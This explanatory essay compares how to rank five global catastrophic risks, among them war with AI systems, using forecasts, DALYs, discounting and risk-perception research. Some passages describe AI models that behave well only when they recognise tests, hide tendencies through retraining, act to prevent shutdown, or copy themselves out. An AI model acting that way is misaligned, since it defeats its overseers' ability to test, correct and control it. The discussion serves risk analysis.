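This is a good reply to the five-attack example, but not to the two-plan one, where the attacker never sees the defenders' estimates. A probability can still be useful if analysts calculate it separately for each possible defence and allow for what the attacker might find out. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis* (2024) describes part of such a method, which builds a scenario's probability from steps that each depend on the earlier ones. The National Research Council accepted in 2010 that conditional probabilities could capture some of the dependence, but it didn't think they could easily represent how each choice feeds back on the others.

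The British government ranks attacks and natural disasters together anyway. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, officials weigh an attacker's intent and capability against the target's vulnerability to produce a single likelihood, which they plot on the same grid as non-malicious risks. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) groups likelihoods into broad bands, such as 1–5% and 5–25%, which avoids some of the false precision that the American committee criticised.

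But the register assesses the likelihood of malicious risks over two years, because they can change quickly, and of other risks over five. An attack with a 4% chance over two years falls in the 1–5% band. At a constant rate, its chance over five years would be almost 10%, which is in the next band up. The grid therefore makes attacks look less likely than natural hazards that occur equally often.

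### How far an AI system resembles an adversary

Of the five threats on the list, asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions clearly fit the model of a blind hazard. Nuclear war involves governments that watch and respond to one another, and the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) still describes adaptive adversaries as a significant challenge for risk analysis. Some of the routes to war it lists, though, start with accidents or false information. Pathogens don't plan, but they can evolve resistance to drugs, so natural pandemics don't fit the blind model perfectly.

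An AI system could be a more capable adversary than a terrorist group. It might have read published research on how developers test and monitor such systems. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so passing a test could be much weaker evidence that a model is safe.

Suppose a system completes 1,000 independent tests without a dangerous failure. If failures are accidents that are just as likely in tests as in use, this is strong evidence of safety. The failure rate is probably below 0.3%, because a system with that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing every test. But if the system recognises tests and behaves well only then, the results are almost no evidence of safety, because it could pass every test however often it would fail in use.

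AI systems differ from terrorists because people design, train and deploy them. Developers decide what behaviour to reward, which computers a system can reach and whether to release it. The threat in the formula therefore depends partly on the defenders' own decisions, whereas a government cannot retrain a terrorist group or examine its members' thoughts. But retraining a model until it passes every test may remove a dangerous tendency or only teach the model to hide it. The tendency could survive this way without the model planning it, much as bacteria become resistant to drugs without planning to.

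Defences can also move the danger from the machine to its users. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that misaligned general AI poses catastrophic risks, but that aligned AI, which pursues the goals people give it, creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk, though in principle other techniques need not. On a list that counts misuse separately, successful alignment work could therefore lower the entry for machine conflict and raise the one for misuse. A reader who looked only at the first entry would overestimate how much safer people had become.

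### Harm without an opponent

Perhaps most harm from AI will come from accidents or slow changes in institutions. A hospital might rely on a faulty system, or governments might gradually hand over decisions until nobody could take them back. The British register classes the evolving impact of AI as a *chronic* risk, a long-term problem that wears down the economy, security or way of life. The government assesses such risks separately from sudden emergencies.

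If this view is right, the adversary model would mislead planners. Repairing the most common software fault makes people safer because the danger doesn't move elsewhere in response. Engineers can learn how often a system fails by testing it, and can use past accidents to help predict future ones. In the kind of slow institutional change that Kasirzadeh calls accumulative, there may be no attack to repel, and companies and officials are the ones who adapt to defences. For example, if one country restricted the training of powerful models, companies might move the work to another.

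*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, separates these cases. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. Mistakes have no adversary, and structural risks arise from interactions among many people and systems, no single one of which is at fault. According to the paper, severe harm from mistakes should be significantly less likely than from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering works well when nothing is trying to defeat it. The paper describes structural risks as a much bigger category and notes that each may need its own solution.

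These opinions are compatible if accidents cause most AI disasters but few of the largest ones. An accident can kill fifty people before anyone reacts. To kill 800 million, it would have to keep spreading while people around the world tried to stop it, which is easier to imagine if the system is working against them. So the adversary model suits the machine-conflict entry on the five-threat list, but fits a quiet loss of control much less well.

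### Forecasts that change the outcome

The attacker in Brown and Cox's example made a forecast wrong by reading it and acting on it. A forecast about AI can also change the outcome through the people who read it, even if no machine reads it. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 15% if companies keep training stronger models and 2% if governments make them stop. Suppose too that governments will act only if forecasters put the risk at 10% or more.

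If governments respond only to forecasts of 10% or more, and their response cuts the true risk from 15% to 2%, no published forecast can be correct. A forecast of 15% would lower the risk to 2%, while a forecast of 2% would prompt no action and leave the risk at 15%. Forecasters would face this problem even if they knew every fact about the technology.

Forecasts can also raise the risk by helping to cause the rapid, dangerous progress they predict. A company that hears a rival will soon build a very powerful system may shorten its own safety tests to keep up, and the rival may then do the same.

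None of this applies to an eruption. Geologists' estimates have no effect on the magma. A warning could persuade governments to store food, which would reduce deaths, but the eruption would be just as likely. Asteroids are an exception among natural hazards, because a forecast of an impact could lead people to deflect the asteroid.

Reactions to a forecast can affect both whether an AI catastrophe happens and how many people it kills, so forecasters should give a separate probability for each policy. In the example, they would publish 15% without a halt and 2% with one, and both figures could stay correct whatever governments decided. The University of Queensland's survey similarly asked experts to judge AI risks with and without practical precautions. The National Academies' 2023 report on nuclear risks also suggests that decision makers may find relative risks more useful than absolute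 ones. Giving AI a single figure in a ranking would still require estimating how likely governments are to order the halt. If that chance is even, the figure is 8.5%, but two people who agree completely about the technology could enter anything from 2% to 15% because they disagree about politics.

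## Choosing what to rank by

Two people who agree on every probability can still order the five threats differently if one ranks them by the chance of extinction and the other by the number of deaths a government could prevent. The table lists nine criteria and the threat each one moves towards the top. Its probabilities are the superforecasters' medians from the 2022 tournament.

| Criterion | Threat it favours | Reason |
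|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | Machine conflict | 0.38% by 2100 for AI, against 0.074% for nuclear weapons and less than 0.01% for natural causes |
| Expected deaths | Machine conflict or nuclear war | The totals are so close that changing one assumption reverses them |
| Preventable loss | Natural pandemic | Vaccines and disease surveillance already work, whereas nobody can stop an eruption |
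| Loss to future generations | Machine conflict | Extinction and permanent loss of control both affect everyone who would have lived later |
| Cost of reducing the risk | Asteroid or comet impact | Telescopes cost little compared with the possible harm, and astronomers can check what they achieve |
| Neglect | Supervolcanic eruption | Foods that grow without sunlight, which survivors would need, attract little money |
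| Warning time | Nuclear war | Missiles can arrive within about half an hour |
| Reversibility | Machine conflict | AI systems in control could stop people from taking it back |
| Who is responsible | Machine conflict and nuclear war | Known companies and governments create the danger and could reduce it |

Each of the five threats ranks first or ties for first on at least one criterion, so an author who chose the criterion after seeing the estimates could put any of them at the top.

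Some criteria, such as warning time, can also support opposite rankings. A short warning is a reason to prepare for nuclear war now, since nobody can build up food stores in half an hour. But a long warning makes preparation more effective. Astronomers noticed asteroid 2024 YR4 almost eight years before its possible impact, which would have left time to plan a deflection or an evacuation. An AI system that behaved well only because it recognised when it was being tested might give no warning.

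Reversibility depends on how bad the disaster is. The cooling after an eruption fades within years and epidemics end, so survivors could rebuild, but extinction is irreversible whatever the cause. A war with machines is the only threat on the list whose outcome could be permanent even if most people survived. Some people would add dread to these criteria, although dread depends on public feeling as well as on the threat.

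### The Lancet Commission's list

In October 2026, the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of doctors, economists and other experts, published an unusually broad attempt to compare threats on one scale. Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, and the health economist Christopher Murray led the three-year effort. The commission measured threats in disability-adjusted life-years, or DALYs. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death.

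The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* describes how the commission estimated the loss that policy could prevent for each threat. The commission modelled a plausible best future and a plausible worst one from 2025 to 2100, and took the difference between them.

Dockrill (2026) reports in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* that 15 threats each exceeded one billion preventable DALYs, about the harm of two COVID-19 pandemics. Obesity, together with poor diet and inactivity, came first at 23.1 billion. Low educational attainment and income inequality followed, and the rest included smoking, air pollution, climate change, conventional war and natural pandemics. These figures overlap, so adding them would count some losses more than once. If a poor man who smokes and is obese dies of a heart attack, his lost years could count toward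 three threats.

The commission ranked the other two of its 17 threats, malicious AI and nuclear war, above the rest because both have "extinction potential" this century, although it considers extinction unlikely. It ranked the next group by preventable loss. It left out asteroids and supervolcanoes, which could in theory also cause extinction, because it considered them too improbable before 2100. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a summary of an interview recorded before publication, quotes Murray as saying "We excluded meteors". The commission also omitted mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because nobody has made any and it is too early to estimate the danger.

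Accounts of the one-billion-DALY threshold differ. Dockrill describes it as preventable loss, but Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, quotes Kanem as saying that each of the 15 threats would cause a billion DALYs in the commission's main forecast. A disease that causes 20 billion DALYs in the best future and 20.5 billion in the worst would meet the threshold as Kanem describes it but not as Dockrill does, because policy could prevent only half a billion.

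### What the 0.4% refers to

The commission had no past human extinctions to model, so for AI it relied on forecasts. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and AI specialists put it at 3%. Anderson traces both figures to the 2022 tournament.

Those forecasts were about AI in general. Hadshar gives the question as how likely AI was to cause human extinction, with no mention of malice. The written arguments also covered what AI systems themselves might want, which bears on machine conflict rather than human misuse. Some forecasters thought a system might act first to prevent a shutdown, or use up resources that people need to survive. Others expected it to look for resources in space instead.

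Another forecast supports this reading. The superforecasters gave engineered pathogens only a 0.01% chance of causing extinction by 2100. A pathogen designed with AI is still an engineered pathogen, so if their answers were consistent, such weapons could account for at most about a fortieth of the 0.38% they gave AI. The answers may not be consistent, because they are medians and the pathogen question came in a separate survey after the tournament. Still, they suggest that new biological weapons, the commission's main example of malicious AI, explain little of the 0.38%.

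The commission's category covers more than its name suggests. *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) quotes a passage from the report that includes loss of control to "agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence". The 0.4% therefore roughly fits what the commission put in the category, but readers who take the name literally will overestimate the danger from human attackers. Using 0.4% for the machine-conflict entry in the five-threat list would also count misuse and accidents, so for that entry it is an upper limit on the superforecasters' estimate.

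### Extinction and obesity on one scale

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. If they have 40 years left on average, extinction would cost them about 330 billion life-years. A year of life lost to early death counts as one DALY, so the expected losses can go beside the commission's figure for obesity:

- Extinction from AI at 0.4%: 330 billion × 0.004 ≈ 1.3 billion
- Extinction from AI at 3%: 330 billion × 0.03 ≈ 9.9 billion
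- Extinction from nuclear war at 0.074%: 330 billion × 0.00074 ≈ 0.24 billion
- Obesity, preventable loss: 23.1 billion

The calculation assumes extinction happens today. If it happened in 2080, many of the victims would be people not yet born, but the death toll would be at least as high, since the commission expects the population to peak at 9.5 billion in 2064.

Whether AI outranks obesity for people now alive depends on which forecaster one believes. Obesity's expected loss of life-years is about 18 times AI's on the superforecasters' estimate and a little over twice AI's on the specialists'. The two would be equal if the chance of extinction from AI were 7%. Some people close to the technology think the chance is higher. Anderson reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than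 10%, which implies an expected loss of over 33 billion life-years.

Extinction from nuclear war adds up to less than a billion on its own. Most of the danger comes from wars that leave survivors. Adding the superforecasters' 3.9% chance of a nuclear catastrophe short of extinction, and assuming it kills a tenth of humanity, brings the total to about 1.5 billion.

The same arithmetic supports leaving out the two natural hazards. The superforecasters' medians for non-anthropogenic causes give an expected loss of only about 30 million life-years. The geological record allows a higher figure because it implies about a 0.44% chance of a super-eruption by 2100. But an eruption would still have to kill about 70% of humanity for the expected loss to reach a billion life-years.

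### Expected loss and preventable loss

The comparison with obesity is not yet fair, because 23.1 billion is a preventable loss and 9.9 billion is an expected loss. Expected loss is all the harm a threat is likely to do, and preventable loss is only the part of that harm that depends on what people decide.

Ranking threats by total damage and ranking them by preventable damage can give opposite results. Suppose one disease will cause between 20 billion and 25 billion DALYs, depending on policy, while another will cause between zero and 8 billion. The first does far more damage under any policy, but policy can prevent up to 8 billion DALYs from the second and only 5 billion from the first. A government with a limited budget might therefore achieve more by working on the second.

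For AI, the preventable loss depends on how much policy can reduce the probability of extinction. If careless development leaves a 3% chance of extinction and careful development reduces it to 1%, the preventable loss is 2% of 330 billion life-years, or 6.6 billion. If nothing can change the 3%, the preventable loss is zero, though the expected loss is still 9.9 billion. Some of the loss from an eruption is also preventable, because stored food would save lives.

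Comparing the best and worst futures works well for obesity, where both are plausible rates of illness, but badly for extinction. If the worst plausible future for AI is one in which everybody dies, the gap is the whole 330 billion DALYs, more than the 246 billion the commission expects from all disease and injury between 2025 and 2100. It is more useful to compare the *probability* of extinction under good and bad policies, as in the 3% and 1% example. That requires two forecasts, and the tournament asked only for the overall chance.

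### Counting people who have not been born

Obesity shortens lives, but extinction would also prevent all later ones, and counting those later lives changes the ranking greatly. The table shows how many years of future population, at 8.2 billion people, must be counted for each extinction risk to equal obesity's 23.1 billion DALYs.

| Cause of extinction | Chance by 2100 | Years of future population needed |
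|---|---|---|
| AI, according to AI specialists | 3% | about 94 |
| AI, according to superforecasters | 0.4% | about 700 |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | about 3,800 |
| Non-anthropogenic causes | 0.0043% | about 66,000 |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | about 157,000 |

Mammal species commonly last far longer than any of these periods, so anyone who weighs all future lives equally will probably rank obesity below every row. The order among the threats also changes. Natural pandemics rank above impacts and eruptions by expected deaths, because a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity is more likely than an impact or eruption that does. They rank below both once the distant future dominates, because only the chance of extinction then matters much.

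Counting the future lives that extinction would prevent can make its toll far larger. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) considers the risk that a particle collider could accidentally destroy the Earth. He supposes that 10 billion people might live on the planet at any time for another billion years, each for about a century. Destroying the Earth would then prevent 10^17 lives, ten million times as many as it would end. On that count, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is as bad as 100 million deaths.

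Kent counts future lives because he sees no good reason to prefer an unknown contemporary to an unknown successor. He also cites British radiation policy, which protects people living at any time in the future at least as much as people alive now. As a second argument, he asks whether killing everybody would be far worse than killing almost everybody if the planet stayed fit for life. The number of deaths is nearly the same, so someone who answers yes must care about something besides the number of deaths, most likely the generations that could follow the survivors.

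The radiation policy doesn't fully support Kent's argument, since it protects people who will exist and could fall ill, not those who will never exist because humanity has died out. Many philosophers doubt that people who never exist lose anything. Kent raises this difficulty when he asks "a cost to whom?" He thinks the cost falls on both the people who never live and the people who lose their descendants, but concedes that each answer has problems.

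Economists usually *discount* the future, which means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) uses a discount rate of zero in its main calculation, on the grounds that people count equally whenever they live, and then tests other rates. The choice matters because, at 3% a year, an endless series of future years is worth only about 33 years at today's value (1 ÷ 0.03). That is less than the 40 years the average living person has left, so at this rate AI would stay below obesity on either forecast.

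The philosopher David Thorstad has a different objection, which holds even if every future life counts equally. People who think extinction is a serious danger this century often expect the danger to continue. If it does, humanity probably doesn't have a billion years ahead of it, because surviving this century would still leave it exposed to the next century's risk.

In a simple model, the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect 1/*r* centuries of life in total, counting this one. Removing the risk for this century raises the chance of survival by *r*, so the expected gain is *r* × 1/*r*, or one century. With a 20% risk, that is 20% of five centuries, and with a 1% risk, it is 1% of a hundred. The gain is the same at any level of risk because a higher risk makes removing it for one century more likely to prevent extinction, but also shortens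 the future humanity can expect afterward.

One century of 8.2 billion people is 820 billion life-years, which is tiny compared with Kent's total but 35 times the figure for obesity. The superforecasters attributed 0.38 percentage points of a 1% total risk of extinction to AI. If every later century carried the same 1% risk, removing AI's share this century would be worth about 310 billion life-years, and removing even a thirteenth of that share would match the figure for obesity. Thorstad's argument refutes the claim that almost any reduction in extinction risk must outweigh everything else, but AI still ranks above obesity unless people can do very little about AI.

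Ord and others reply that humanity is passing through an unusually risky period and could become much safer afterwards, perhaps because a well-behaved superintelligence would remove other threats. If the risk fell to one in a million per century and stayed there, surviving this century would again be worth an enormous amount. Thorstad doubts that anyone has good evidence for such a large and lasting fall. The argument for giving the distant future overwhelming weight therefore depends on a forecast of the risk in every later century, which is even harder to test than the forecasts for 2100.

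Governments can have good reason to spend more on preventing catastrophes without accepting any of this. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* cites Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who use standard cost-benefit analysis to argue for spending much more.

### Natural risks and imposed ones

Kent's main subject was a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some people feared that it could create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would start a reaction that consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. One group added that the chance of disaster over the collider's ten-year life was below 1 in 50 million, since the stars had survived similar natural collisions.

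Kent multiplied that limit by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He thought the laboratory would never have got permission for an experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public, so this limit alone could not justify running it. The actual risk may well have been zero, but he objected that physicists had described the limit as safe without asking what risk the public would accept.

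Some people involved in the decision suggested comparing the collider's risk with natural risks. An asteroid ten kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Since humans might survive the impact, the yearly risk of extinction might be as low as one in a billion. By this reasoning, which Kent calls the argument of dominant risk, a smaller artificial risk is acceptable because people already live with the larger natural one.

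Kent rejects judging a collider's risk by comparing it with natural risks. Nearly everyone alive will die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent could not excuse itself by pointing out that natural causes kill far more. The collider's risk would add to the natural risk, which exists either way. Asteroids are also a poor standard because people may be able to deflect them. Kent admits that many thoughtful people find the comparison reasonable and that his reply is only a sketch.

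He preferred to compare the collider with other risks that governments regulate. British rules for nuclear waste required operators to keep reducing the risk of certain accidents, which would typically kill about five people, until it was below one in a million per year. Scaled to the whole human population, that standard allows a yearly risk of at most about 10^−15.

Suppose AI developers reduced the risk of extinction from their systems to 1 in 10,000 per century, which is Ord's estimate for all natural hazards except pandemics. AI and these natural hazards would then tie on a list ordered by probability. The argument of dominant risk would imply that AI is about as acceptable as the volcanoes and asteroids people already live with. But the expected number of deaths from AI would be 820,000 per century, and the yearly risk would be a billion times the limit Kent derived from radiation policy.

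Developers could answer that AI, unlike asteroids, brings benefits. Kent accepts that benefits can justify a risk that isn't negligible. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) mentions a relevant benefit, that safe AI could automate work on preventing other catastrophes. However, the benefits would have to be large enough for the people who bear the risk, and most of them have had no say. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, quote Samuel Marks, an Anthropic research lead, as saying that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that senior employees tend to be more concerned. They also report that the companies are pressing ahead while asking for regulation or a global pause.

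Responsibility for a catastrophe shouldn't change the estimate of its harm, since a famine kills the same people whether a volcano or a war darkened the sky, but it does change who should act. A government can tell a company to stop training a model, or negotiate with another government over its missiles, but it can only prepare for an eruption. Anyone deciding whether to license a dangerous technology should also give great weight to who is imposing the risk.

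### What the next dollar buys

*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* advises paying most attention to the largest risk of extinction. In its example, the largest risk has a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 and the next largest 1 in 10 billion. Cutting the larger risk by a tenth does 20,000 times as much good as halving the smaller one.

Starting with the largest risk makes sense if reducing each risk costs about the same, but the costs are often very different. Spending priorities should depend on how much expected harm the next dollar removes, so a small risk can come first if people know a cheap way to reduce it.

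Before the surveys, large asteroids were a small threat that was still worth spending money to reduce. The average chance of an impact by an asteroid wider than one kilometre is about 1 in 6,000 per century. If one such impact in ten would kill a tenth of humanity, the expected number of deaths is about 14,000 per century, tiny compared with the estimates for AI or nuclear war. If a $1 billion search would find 95% of these asteroids, and people could deflect half of those found to be on course for Earth, the search would save about 6,500 lives on average, at roughly $150,000 each. US regulators commonly treat preventing one death as worth more than $10 million.

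The search also tells governments, before they pay for an expensive mission to deflect an asteroid, whether they need one. The surveys alone cut the estimated risk to about 1 in 120,000 per century. The cost-benefit paper cites a 2007 analysis by Jason Matheny, who similarly concluded that halving the risk of extinction from asteroids would be worth far more than it cost.

Spending on AI safety is hard to compare with the asteroid search because nobody knows how to measure how much it reduces the risk. At the superforecasters' 0.4% risk of extinction from AI, the expected number of deaths is about 33 million, so $1 billion spent on AI safety would save as many lives as the asteroid search if it cut the risk by only one part in 5,000. But the money might reduce the risk by a tenth, do nothing, or raise it by helping companies release stronger systems sooner. For asteroids, astronomers can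 count those they have found and estimate how many remain.

A government could reasonably pay for the asteroid search immediately and still spend far more on AI over the following decades. The search is cheap and produces a definite result, while the first money for AI might go mainly to finding out which safety work succeeds. Delaying the search until someone settles the probability of an AI catastrophe would save little and leave people exposed to a danger they already know how to reduce.

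Neglect is a useful clue to where cheap opportunities remain. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* quotes Matheny, who explains the shortage of money by calling the prevention of extinction a market failure, because a person who pays for it gets no noticeable benefit. This applies to all five threats, though not equally at any given time. According to figures in the cost-benefit paper, the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020 and billions on making AI more capable. In a field that small, the most promising projects may still lack funding.

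But a neglected problem may also be one that nobody knows how to solve, and more money doesn't help until someone has an idea worth testing. For example, spending on preventing a supervolcanic eruption would probably achieve nothing, but research on emergency foods could still save lives after one.

The best use of money changes as people make progress. When the search for large asteroids began, almost all were unknown, and each new telescope could find many. Now that few remain undiscovered, another dollar buys more if astronomers spend it on finding smaller asteroids, although one only 140 metres wide would be too small to kill a tenth of humanity.

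## How fear and vividness distort the order

In April 1995 a bomb destroyed much of a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. That summer about 600 people died in Chicago during five days of heat. The National Research Council notes that many Americans can remember where they were when the bomb went off, but few recall the deaths in Chicago. Unlike the bombing, the heat had no culprit and killed people one by one rather than in a moment.

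*Emotional salience* is how strongly a threat draws attention and stirs emotion, regardless of its probability or size. It can distort a ranking because most estimates on the five-threat list depend at least partly on judgement, and people may give higher numbers to threats that are frightening or easy to picture. A war with machines is both, but it also resembles a film plot, which can make it seem absurd, so salience could push the AI entry up or down.

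### Judging from memory

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people in Oregon how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. They told one group that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000, to give a sense of scale. The table shows some of that group's average estimates. These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high guesses.

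| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |

The group judged homicide almost as deadly as stroke, though stroke killed eleven times as many people. It also thought floods killed more people than asthma, but asthma killed nine times as many.

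One explanation is that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut called the *availability heuristic*. It works well if examples come to mind about as often as the events happen, but news coverage can make some events easier to recall than others that are more common. Lichtenstein and colleagues found 9.6 times as many reported deaths from homicide as from suicide in 184 days of a local newspaper, though suicide killed more people. They found no reported deaths from diabetes.

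The study became standard evidence that the media distort people's sense of danger. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) found this evidence weaker than its reputation. The original study had not tested statistically whether people misjudged dramatic causes of death, such as homicide and tornadoes, differently from quiet ones, such as diabetes. Pachur ran that test and added data from two later studies that asked the same questions in Germany and Switzerland. In all three countries, the media gave dramatic causes more attention than their death tolls warranted. However, only the Americans clearly overestimated those causes, and the three studies together gave moderate evidence that drama made no difference to people's estimates. The best predictor of those estimates was how many deaths from each cause people could recall among those they knew.

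If people judge global catastrophes in the same way, films about hostile robots would do little to raise their estimates of the risk of war with machines. Personal experience would lower those estimates, because nobody knows a victim of such a war. Of the five threats listed, only a pandemic has killed someone most people could have known. Judging by acquaintances would therefore put pandemics first and make the other four seem almost impossible. That impression is roughly right for large asteroids, but for nuclear war and AI it mainly reflects how new the technology is.

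Pachur's result covers estimates of how often familiar causes kill people. Media coverage could still make people more worried, and a film could raise someone's fear of AI without changing how likely they think a war with machines is.

### Losing the sense of scale

Participants could usually tell which of two causes of death was more common. In another of the experiments by Lichtenstein and colleagues, students chose correctly 71% of the time, and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, 77% of the time. They were much worse at judging how large the difference was. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, so their estimates covered too narrow a range. All diseases combined killed about 870,000 times as many people as botulism, a rare form of food poisoning, but the estimates in the first experiment differed by a factor of only about 210.

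A compressed sense of scale can leave the order of a list intact and still make the list a bad guide for dividing a budget. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median estimates were 0.38% for extinction from AI and 0.0018% for extinction from natural pathogens, a ratio of about 210 to 1. Someone with a compressed sense of scale might write 1% and 0.2% instead. A foundation that divided its money between the two risks in proportion to those compressed estimates would give natural pathogens a sixth of it, compared with about half a percent under the superforecasters' figures.

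The form of the question can add to the problem. A chance of one in a million is 0.0001% when written as a percentage, and many people won't use that many decimal places. This may help explain why members of the public in the survey described earlier gave far lower estimates when they answered in odds.

People may compress death tolls in the same way. A war that kills 800 million people and one that kills 8 billion can both feel like the worst thing imaginable. A person who ranks by feeling could rank them equally, even though the second kills ten times as many people and leaves no survivors.

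### Detailed stories

In April 1982, psychologists asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia about disasters that might happen the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average was 2.2%. The others estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood, and their average was 3.1%. The second answer should have been lower, because every flood caused by a Californian earthquake is also a flood in North America.

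Psychologists call this error the *conjunction fallacy*. Adding a cause makes an outcome easier to imagine, but the two together can't be more likely than the outcome alone. Professionals made the same mistake at a forecasting conference in Istanbul that July. One group gave an average chance of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave an average chance of 0.47% that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would break off relations that year.

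Accounts of an AI takeover often include specific details. For example, a company cuts its safety tests short to beat a rival, the new model copies itself to other computers, and it then releases a pathogen. If each of these three details were present in half of all machine conflicts, independently of the others, the full story would cover only one conflict in eight. A reader who finds the story convincing and gives it a 2% chance must then accept a 16% chance of machine conflict overall, which the same reader might reject if asked directly.

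People can also underestimate a risk that could arise in many ways. If a conflict could start in twenty separate ways, each with a 0.1% chance, the total chance is about 2%. Someone who looks at them one at a time may dismiss each as far-fetched and conclude that the total is close to zero. A vivid story about one route therefore leads people to overestimate the risk of a war with machines, but they may underestimate it when they have no particular route in mind.

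Stories also affect which version of the threat gets attention. In the introduction to their anthology, Beard and Hobson discuss the flood myth in the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, in which an outside force nearly destroys the world and one person, warned in advance, survives. They see similar elements in speculation about a hastily built AI that eliminates people because it is indifferent to human values. They expect that slow damage from within society, which makes a weaker story, will never hold people's attention in the same way. If they are right, readers will think more about sudden takeover than about a gradual loss of control, regardless of which is more likely.

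Asking for counts instead of percentages can reduce the conjunction fallacy. In another question from the same research, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack at all. When the psychologists instead asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, the share who made this mistake fell to 25%. Forecasters could similarly imagine 1,000 versions of this century, count those with a machine conflict, and then count how many of those follow a particular story. Nobody knows the true counts, but the exercise would make it obvious that the story can't happen more often than the conflict.

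### Dread and human causes

People can know how many deaths a danger causes and still disagree about how serious it is. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) describes surveys in which different groups ranked thirty activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts considered surgery, X-rays and swimming riskier than the public did. Their rankings broadly followed annual deaths, while the public's also depended on other qualities of the activities.

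Slovic groups many of these qualities under two headings, *dread* and *unfamiliarity*. A danger scores high on dread if it seems uncontrollable, could kill many people at once, or falls unfairly on people who gain nothing from it. It scores high on unfamiliarity if it is new, hard to observe or poorly understood by scientists. A machine conflict would probably score high on both. An asteroid impact would arouse dread too, but would probably score lower on unfamiliarity because people have long known about asteroids and astronomers understand their movements well.

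Dread can lead to deaths when people act on it alone. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some Americans were afraid to fly and drove instead, although driving was more dangerous.

People also judge harm more severely when humans cause it. In four experiments reported in *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards*, Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014) found that participants thought the same number of bird deaths from an oil spill was worse when people had caused the spill than when nature had. Participants also judged nuclear power more negatively than solar power when given identical risk information, because their feelings about each technology affected how they interpreted the numbers.

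On the five-threat list, this tendency would raise machine conflict and nuclear war relative to the natural hazards. A super-eruption and an AI system that each killed 800 million people would do equal harm under the definition of expected loss, but many readers would probably rank the AI system first. The experiment with birds concerned how bad an outcome seemed, so it is not evidence that people also exaggerate the likelihood of human-caused disasters.

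### Does salience raise or lower the AI entry?

People may rank a war with machines too high because it is new, deliberate and made by people, and because films have given them detailed pictures of it. They may also rank it too low, since it has no remembered victims and could begin in many ways that each seem unlikely. Someone who associates it with science fiction may refuse to consider it at all.

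The Forecasting Research Institute provides some evidence. In its 2026 survey, it asked superforecasters and the public, as well as experts, how likely AI was to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050:

| Group | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| General public | 35% |
| AI experts | 62% |
| Superforecasters | 70% |

The public gave the lowest estimate, about half the superforecasters', though it should have given the highest if films made people overestimate every danger from AI. The experts' figure could partly reflect the attention they pay to their own subject. That explains the superforecasters' figure less well, because they are not chosen for their knowledge of AI, and their counterparts in the 2022 tournament were much less worried than experts about extinction.

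The survey question was not about a takeover, though. Forecasters most often named infrastructure faults and cyberattacks as the likely source of harm, followed by military systems. Fewer mentioned transport accidents or people deliberately using AI as a weapon. The public might underestimate undramatic accidents, such as a software fault that shuts down a power grid, and still overestimate the chance of a war with machines. A lower estimate is also not necessarily a mistake, since nobody yet knows whether the event will happen. The answer may come fairly soon, because experts and superforecasters thought that if the event does happen, there is a one in four chance it will be by 2031.

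Little evidence therefore supports the complaint that ordinary people fear AI because they have seen too many films. The public gave a lower estimate than specialists did for the harm specialists consider most likely, and Pachur's analysis suggests that people can discount what they know only from the media. It is still unclear whether the public overestimates or underestimates the chance of a takeover. To find out, researchers could ask the same people about two events of equal size, such as fifty deaths from a faulty control system and fifty deaths caused by an AI system acting against its operators. They could also measure the effect of a film by showing one to half of the participants beforehand.

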